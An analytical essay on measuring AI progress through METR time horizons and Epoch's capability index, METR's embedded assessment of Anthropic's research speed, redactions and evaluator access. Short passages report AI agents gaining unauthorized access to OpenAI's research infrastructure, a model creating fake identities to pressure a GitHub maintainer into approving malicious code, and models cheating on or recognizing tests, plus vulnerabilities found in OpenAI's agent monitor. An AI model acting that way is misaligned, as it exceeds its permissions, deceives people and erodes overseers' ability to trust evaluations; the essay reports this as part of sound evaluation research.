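Here p is the chance of success, and a and b are constants for the model. The chance is 50% where the right side equals zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b). Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 0.7. It would succeed at 67% of one-hour tasks, 80% of half-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for this model would be half an hour.

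METR's curve has the same shape as Epoch AI's, but it uses the logarithm of the time a task takes humans instead of estimated difficulty. METR's results are therefore in hours rather than arbitrary points.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

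The hours METR reports measure how long the tasks take people, regardless of how long the AI takes. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours can probably do some 27-hour tasks reliably and others hardly ever, rather than having an even chance at each. Nguyen and Fithian looked at models' repeated attempts at the same task and found that in 83% of cases, all the attempts succeeded or all failed. If attempts were independent, this would have happened about 60% of the time.

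The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the human completion times within their uncertainty, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two engineers would make them 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for one important bias. If METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they should, which would affect the doubling time too.

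That analysis kept the same tasks, but changing the tasks affects the results more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an earlier update that added and removed tasks. The update lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, which raises estimated growth from tenfold to seventeenfold a year. Choices in the analysis add to the uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one modeling mistake cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

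### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI found that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. Ho and colleagues had already found the same break, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale, or from about 8 to 16 points a year on the public one. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

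In simulations where AI progressed at a constant pace, the method still falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. The break in the index is therefore only moderate evidence by itself.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, to the early part of each data series and checked how well they predicted later models' results. On three of four measures (the ECI, the time horizon and a mathematics index), a single straight line did worse than accelerating curves. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data don't show whether progress moved to a faster steady pace or is still accelerating.

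The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speedup. This is the set of unfamiliar machine-learning tasks on which open-weight models were slow to match o1. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures that did show a speedup focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

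The ECI looks different if we follow each company separately. nostalgebraist did this and dated OpenAI's one speedup to 2024 and Anthropic's to late 2025. A chart of the best model at each date can hide this difference in timing, because the lead passes between companies. As a rough check, the table uses Epoch AI's published scores to give the average gain in ECI points per year between pairs of models.

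| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Up to mid-2024 | 4 (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o) | 11 (Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Mid-2024 to late 2025 | 15 (GPT-4o to GPT-5.2) | 14 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Late 2025 to November 2026 | 24 (GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra) | 25 (Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2) |

Both of the speedups nostalgebraist describes are visible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its assessment inside Anthropic, also put the recent pace at about twice the earlier one. But OpenAI seems to have sped up a second time, which doesn't fit the idea of one speedup per company.

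These rates depend on the choice of starting model and on uncertain scores, though. Starting from GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.2 lowers OpenAI's latest rate from 24 to 19. Claude 2's score could be between 106 and 125, so Anthropic's first rate could be between 5 and 25. The scores for November 2026 also come from a later fit of the index, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score is approximate because Epoch AI reported only that it roughly tied Fable 5.2.

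Alternatively, the tests may have changed rather than the pace of progress. Many of the hard benchmarks that appeared around 2024 test mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. If the index gives those skills more weight than it used to, newer models will seem to improve faster even if their other skills progress as before. The time horizon could have a similar problem. METR drew its tasks from three collections, one of which supplied most of the very short tasks, so as models improved, their results came to depend more on a different collection. If both measures had started to rely on tests that suited reasoning models, the fact that they sped up in the same year is weaker evidence that progress itself did.

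### Twice as fast in what unit?

Saying that progress doubled in speed requires a point on the ECI to represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Nobody has shown that the step from 130 to 140 is as large as the step from 160 to 170. The spacing depends on the formula that Ho and colleagues chose, and another S-shaped curve could fit the same scores about as well while stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. Using a different curve would hardly change the order of the models, but it might change the measured speed of progress.

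Measuring progress in hours has a similar problem, although hours look like a more natural unit. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a horizon of 27 hours was 2.7 hours a year ago. It therefore grew by nine times as many hours in the last year as in AI's whole previous history, even though it doubled no more often than in earlier years.

The ECI and the time horizon are largely the same measurement on different scales. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ECI score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon well (R² = 0.85). By their conversion formula, a gain of 14 ECI points a year corresponds to time horizons growing about ninefold a year, close to METR's tenfold. The ECI chart shows a steady climb and the time horizon chart shows exponential growth almost entirely because their vertical axes differ.

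Nguyen and Fithian show that even equal multiples of time can represent different amounts of progress. In METR's data, tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes, but for longer tasks, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Adjusting for this substantially changed the estimated horizons of models from GPT-4's time but barely changed those of the strongest models.

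Better data could settle some of these disputes. To check whether the change of tests caused the speedup, someone could use the same harness to run models from 2022 to 2026 on one large, fixed set of questions, including some on subjects that companies have not trained for. If the bend in 2024 still appeared, the change of tests would not be the cause. Outsiders can still do this with old open-weight models, but companies have retired many of the closed ones. Results for individual questions would also show whether one S-shaped curve fits every test. Ho and colleagues had to use average scores because nothing else is available for many benchmarks. To date each company's speedup accurately, outsiders would need to know when it finished training its models, not just when it released them.

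A measure tied to something outside the tests might supply the natural unit that more test scores can't. In July 2026, METR proposed the "expenditure horizon," the budget at which hiring people starts to bring better results than running an AI. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labor. It let six AI agents spend heavily on the problem and estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured the results again, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements.

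A dollar is worth the same anywhere on the scale, so the result is easier to interpret than an ECI score. But the result covers only one problem, and METR based its estimate of human labor costs largely on interviews with two contributors.

### When models outgrow the tests

A test stops being informative when the best models get nearly everything right. On a 200-question test with a slope of 0.1, the ECI formula implies that going from 100 correct answers to 101 raises a model's estimated ability by 0.2 points, while going from 198 to 199 raises it by 7. One lucky guess, or one question with a wrong answer key, would look like half a year of progress. But the fitting program minimizes errors in the scores, so in practice a test with nearly perfect scores has little influence on where it places the best models. Their position depends on the few hard tests that still separate them, but Ho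 and colleagues think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which no model has yet done well.

METR has had too few long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The longest in the set that Nguyen and Fithian studied took 30 hours, and they thought going beyond that would be difficult. But in its November update, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

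Timing people on such tasks is expensive. Four engineers working 100 hours each at $150 an hour cost $60,000 per task, even if all of them succeed. If horizons grow tenfold in the next year, METR will need tasks that take people around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. It will probably have to rely more on estimates of how long people would take, so the human times will become less certain.

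Long tasks whose answers a program can check are also an unusual kind of work. METR's update included some tasks that require judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the time horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in real jobs. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, he puts METR-style horizons at 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A gap of this kind is plausible, since real work is messier than a benchmark. But the exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from ECI scores instead of using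 METR's measurements, and some of the tasks that employees gave to AI may have been impossible for anyone.

### What testing costs

Outside testers are short of time and money. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some now got days to study a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. Several groups often shared one connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limit. Harder tests also use more computing, and some need expensive material. A company asked the testing firm EquiStamp for a harder version of a security benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Such flaws sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with 50 of them would cost at least $2.5 million before anyone ran a model.

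Companies give outsiders early access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies, and that this leads to short deadlines and limited access.

Chan also said that models cheat more than they used to and are learning to recognize when someone is testing them. A successful cheat that nobody notices counts as a solved task and makes progress look faster. A model that recognized a test could hold back, making progress look slower. If newer models do either more often than older ones, the trend will reflect changes in test behavior as well as in ability.

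### Right once, or right every time?

Average scores can hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the models had to answer correctly on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, they averaged 86%.

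The drop from 97% to 86% when questions are repeated shows that many of the errors are inconsistent. A model that has just answered a question correctly may get it wrong the next time, or when the wording changes slightly. If the model always failed the same 3% of the questions, its score would have stayed at 97%. This inconsistency matters most for long tasks, where one wrong step can spoil the result.

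Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks show models' best performance and obscure their worst. The ECI has the same problem because it uses average scores, and METR's 50% horizon sets a low standard of reliability by design.

### Why a trend doesn't reveal its cause

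Outsiders can calculate an ECI score or a time horizon without knowing anything about a model's size, data or training. They can therefore compare closed and open-weight models on the same scale, even if a company keeps its methods secret, as long as it sells access to the model. But these measures don't show what caused an improvement, because a larger training run, better data, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before each answer and a better harness can all raise them.

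Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. They assumed that

ability = k × log(training compute) + q,

where q stands for the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they needed models that a developer had trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. They had enough data on only three such families, all of them versions of Meta's open-weight Llama. With the average k, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold a year. But k differed so much between the families that the possible range ran from no improvement at all to fiftyfold.

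That calculation also requires the training compute of the frontier models, which outsiders can often only estimate. Finding out whether AI is speeding up its own development is even harder. METR points out that this requires estimating how much of the progress came from human researchers and how much from additional training compute. For closed models, the companies have most of the data needed for that estimate.

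## What do evaluators learn inside the companies, and what may they publish?

Outside evaluators who see an AI company's internal data can study questions they couldn't answer by testing a public model, such as whether the company's research is speeding up. METR spent eleven weeks on that question at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can't check the result, so they have to decide how much to trust METR's judgment.

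### What public tests miss

When outsiders test a company's best public model, its employees may already be using a better one. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored about seven points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model, on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) uses METR's chart of Anthropic's scores to estimate that they recently rose by about 29 points a year. At that rate, the seven-point gap equals about three months of progress.

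Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation.

Leaving out internal models also changes the apparent trend. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Including the internal models makes that harder to argue and raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times the earlier rate, a figure from a recent system card, to about 1.9 times.

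Public tests also reveal little about what happens when companies use and test their own models. Holz wrote in *Science* in August 2026 that outsiders could not have discovered or verified that summer's incidents. In one, on July 19, AI agents gained unauthorized access to OpenAI's research infrastructure during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI published a brief report on the breach, which dprkay links to.

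Some incidents affect people outside the company, but those people may be unable to tell what caused them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to an account of an incident that happened while AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the model created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer on GitHub, a code-sharing site, into approving malicious code. The maintainer could see the requests but would have struggled to tell that they came from an AI model in a government test.

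### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any speedup was due to AI. Bot Mutiny puts the staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year's work for one person. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It also saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts of a future model's results.

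This was more access than METR had expected, according to Brinsa, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it did not re-test them and had to rely on Anthropic's scores.

One of the most useful things METR learned was when each model became available to most employees. Outsiders usually know only the release date, which also depends on safety testing, chip supply and business decisions. The internal dates let METR place released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

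METR took no payment for the work. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access and free tokens. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that team member's work.

Most of the team concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain about the size of the speedup and would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

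### How solid is "twice as fast"?

The main public evidence is the AECI trend. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier pace, the last year's progress would have taken almost two years.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

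When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, they explain part of Anthropic's apparent speedup. Its progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would have a similar effect.

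The estimated trend also depends on the choice of models and dates. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fit the scores quite well. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos to start affecting the research raised that figure to 1.69. Two of the unreleased models on the chart have the same dates as public models, and their scores differ from those models' by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay thinks each pair are checkpoints of the same pretrained model. If so, the unreleased models provide less independent evidence of a new trend than the same number of unrelated models would.

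dprkay's lines are informal fits to a few points with large error bars, so 1.63 is no more reliable than 1.9. But they show that someone can accept all of METR's published scores and still get a noticeably smaller speedup. The public evidence makes some acceleration likely without showing that it was twofold. METR's estimate of about two also rests on evidence that readers can't see.

### How much of it is due to AI?

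METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

The interviews suggest how AI could have helped. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas with AI. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speedup came from AI. The staff reported early signs that models could do some of the work on their own, but METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

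If AI really had doubled the pace, it would have to be making researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. In her model, progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute:

total progress = progress from methods + progress from compute.

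Suppose compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three units, triple what they did before. If methods had originally contributed two thirds of the progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Better methods in turn require both researchers' labor and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

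progress from methods ∝ √(labor × experiment compute).

If the compute for experiments stayed the same, tripling the progress from methods would take nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

Anthropic employees, voting with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra finds the result surprisingly close to her estimate, but the match is weak confirmation because she also considers values much higher or lower than ten plausible. Employees who feel 12 times faster at their own tasks also don't necessarily produce 12 times as much useful research, because an experiment that takes an hour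 to set up may still wait days for chips.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed it.

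She may be right, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell. METR's interval extends well below two, and METR compared recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow. If the pace has exactly doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the earlier rate, which no one can distinguish from 2.1 times using public data.

### What Anthropic removed

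Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions, but not most of the key evidence behind them. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe publicly: key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine the AECI scores behind the estimate of 1.9, but not METR's reasons for the 80% attributed to AI, which are redacted. The report also quotes an Anthropic researcher whose favored interpretation is "[redacted non-AI factor]." Readers can't judge whether METR was right to give this explanation less weight, because they don't know what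 the factor is.

METR's outlook is also hard to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year. This may be the report's most important finding for policy, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

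This is a reasonable concern, because the evidence most useful to outsiders is often also the most useful to competitors. A table of how much each new method had improved Anthropic's models would help explain the acceleration but would also show rivals which methods to copy. However, the same reason would justify removing almost anything informative about how a leading company trains its models. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in secrecy and was about to sell shares to the public. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and said the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

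Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. Midway through the work, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives Anthropic's own figures for how it allocates compute, which outsiders cannot yet verify. The company says it plans to have independent evaluators monitor such numbers.

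### What evaluators have corrected

Even with these limits, evaluators have found problems that readers of the public documents would probably have missed. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. As evidence, it cited a survey of how its employees used the model.

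METR found that the survey had too few participants and that its questions were too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on later evidence that included its own tests of the model. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report. METR also published an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make.

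METR found a subtler problem in the next risk report. The public version, from August, described AI's boost to Anthropic's research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR was able to read, was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

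Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate, but readers could easily have thought it meant two was still some way off. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out almost four months later, on November 5, and Anthropic had newer models by then.

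Evaluators also need to check whether companies fix the problems they find. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

In September 2026, AI companies began to promise outsiders more lasting access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed in a September 12 essay to embedding evaluators in the company. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft called for such arrangements. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies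 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

The first partner Anthropic announced was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

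*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. An evaluator that earns money by helping customers use Claude may be reluctant to publish findings that would put those customers off.

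METR followed in October. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and is in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

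Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive information. The November report showed that a company may be able to remove most of the evidence for a conclusion even when it can't block the conclusion itself.

OpenAI is also bringing in outside evaluators, but critics say the first phase of its program falls short of its pledge. OpenAI does sometimes let outsiders examine internal systems, as it did in the three-week test of its monitoring system. But a short project on one system is much narrower than regular access to the people and records behind a company's decisions.

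On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations published an open letter on what embedded evaluation should involve, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several other signatories run evaluation organizations, which would gain influence and work if companies accepted the letter's terms. The table compares the letter's five conditions with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

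| Condition in the letter | METR's assessment, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest | METR took no payment, controlled its conclusions and disclosed one member's job offer |
| Companies embed several organizations and let evaluators share disagreements | The assessment was METR's alone, but METR reported that its team was not unanimous |
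| Evaluators can publish findings and evidence, apart from limited, temporary redactions | Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the key evidence |
| Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings | METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies |
| Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees | METR got records and interviews, but Anthropic could refuse requests |

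Anthropic's arrangement seems weakest on the third condition. The letter allows redactions that protect intellectual property and public safety, and Anthropic could argue that its redactions did both. But the letter also says that the redaction process should be limited in time. Other developers usually match a closed model within a year, so most training methods should become less sensitive fairly quickly.

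The letter doesn't address how hard evaluators should look for deception. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular AI systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

METR's work at Anthropic is closer to the lowest level of this scheme than to the highest, because it was a time-limited project that relied on the company's records. The scheme fits only roughly, since METR was studying the pace of research rather than auditing a system. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR said that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. There is no sign that Anthropic tried to, but METR's methods could not have ruled it out.

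### What the law requires

Neither California nor the European Union has a general rule requiring companies to let outsiders evaluate their frontier models before release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

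The law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and to report serious safety incidents. These disclosures cover some of what public tests miss, but the companies still write the assessments. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less, so the release requirements may not cover them.

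The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and requires the developer to evaluate such a model. The developer can do the testing itself, but companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also commit to using qualified independent evaluators. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

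Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. This right is much stronger than an evaluator's under a voluntary agreement, because the company can't simply end the access. But the officials and experts must protect trade secrets, so the public might still see only their conclusions.

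### Can one team's access replace reproduction?

Inside access is better than reproduction for some questions. To learn how fast Anthropic has been improving its models, or what its researchers have been doing differently, someone has to look at the company's records. An outsider who could afford to rebuild one of the models would not learn either from the rebuilt model.

Reproduction has a different advantage, because nobody needs the original researchers' permission to try it. When Besiroglu and colleagues doubted DeepMind's scaling law, they recovered data from the published chart, refitted the formula and got a different answer. A researcher who doubts METR's 80% has no data to work with. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Another competent team might therefore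 have reached a different conclusion from the same records.

Letting in a second team would help. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a team that studies the evidence judges it correctly 80% of the time. If one team says that the claim is true, there is an 80% chance that it is. If two teams reach that conclusion independently, the chance rises to

0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%.

The calculation assumes that the teams make unrelated mistakes. If both work from the same misleading spreadsheet, the second adds little. The second team should itself choose which records to read and whom to interview, and run its own tests of the unreleased models. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

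Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators often have nothing precise to verify, because companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk and there are no settled methods for measuring it. Evaluators then have to form an overall judgment, and the public learns little about how to make a better one next time. She doubts that the field can develop safety standards this way. Her objection applies more strongly to the attribution of 80% to AI than to the growth in AECI scores, where METR could at least state what it had measured.

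Outsiders can check some of METR's findings later. When Anthropic releases a model that METR knew only from internal scores, anyone with access can test whether it is as capable as those scores implied. Forecasts are even more useful for this. METR saw Anthropic's predictions for a future model, and if the company published them after the model came out, outsiders could judge them as they judged Marin's forecasts. Neither check would show how much of the acceleration was due to AI. To judge that, other researchers would need the redacted evidence. If Anthropic released it after a year, they could see whether they reached the same conclusions as METR, and readers would know better how much to rely on METR's judgment in later reports.

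## Can a claim be verified without disclosing the model?

Outsiders can verify some claims about a closed model while its weights, data and training methods stay secret. Secure hardware lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions, and a cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer. In 2026, researchers got both methods to work on models from 2025. Nobody can yet verify a claim about how a company trained a frontier model while keeping those details secret.

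### Must researchers compare their work with closed models?

*Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023) argues that reviewers of research papers should not demand a baseline that isn't open and reasonably reproducible. A baseline is an existing model that a new method has to beat. Rogers made the proposal a month after OpenAI released GPT-4 without describing how it had built the model.

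She calls a model "open" if anyone can download it, run it offline and share it, and if its developer documents the training data. A model is "reasonably reproducible" if its creators published enough for someone to rebuild it, even if that takes a supercomputer. Most of today's open-weight models would fail both tests, because their developers keep the training data private.

Suppose a researcher's new method beats GPT-4 at summarizing articles. To credit the method, she would have to know that GPT-4 doesn't already use something similar, that the gain didn't come from a difference in size or data, and that neither model had trained on the test articles. OpenAI disclosed none of this. Rogers still accepts GPT-4's score as proof that some unknown combination of current methods can reach that score.

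Rogers's argument is convincing for claims about why one method beats another. It is weaker for readers who only want to know whether a new method is good enough to use, because the obvious comparison is then the best closed model, although her rule still lets authors include one. Rogers goes too far when she says that closed models can't be meaningfully studied. Mathematicians and security researchers have learned a good deal by checking what closed models produce, and she herself calls independent analysis of commercial systems necessary.

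### What secrecy protects

Companies usually defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would help competitors and people who want to misuse the models. Each reason justifies withholding some details much better than others.

| Detail | Would it help competitors? | Would it help misusers? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, they could run or copy the model | Yes, they could remove its safeguards |
| Training data and methods | Yes | Mainly those who can afford to train a model |
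| Model size and training compute | Somewhat | Hardly |
| Answers to test questions | Somewhat, through distillation | Only on dangerous subjects |
| Model version, harness and number of attempts behind a score | Hardly, unless the harness is itself valuable | Hardly |

The misuse argument is strongest for weights. The anti-hate organization ADL warns that a model can lose its protections once someone downloads and modifies it. The developer can't cut off that person's access or take the weights back.

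The competition argument covers more, but Rogers thinks companies that rely on it give up the role of scientific researchers. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026), a paper on verifying machine-learning results, also argues that withholding a paper's code delays competitors only a little if the paper has enough detail for others to reimplement the method, and that without this detail the paper has little scientific value. This argument applies to papers that present a new method, but a test score can be informative even if the company explains nothing about training.

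Some secrecy fits neither reason well. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquires training data. Google had said that it used most of the usual industry methods, but it then listed kinds of data rather than the methods. Competitors already know the usual methods, so naming the ones Google used would probably teach them little. That information might be more useful to copyright holders considering a lawsuit.

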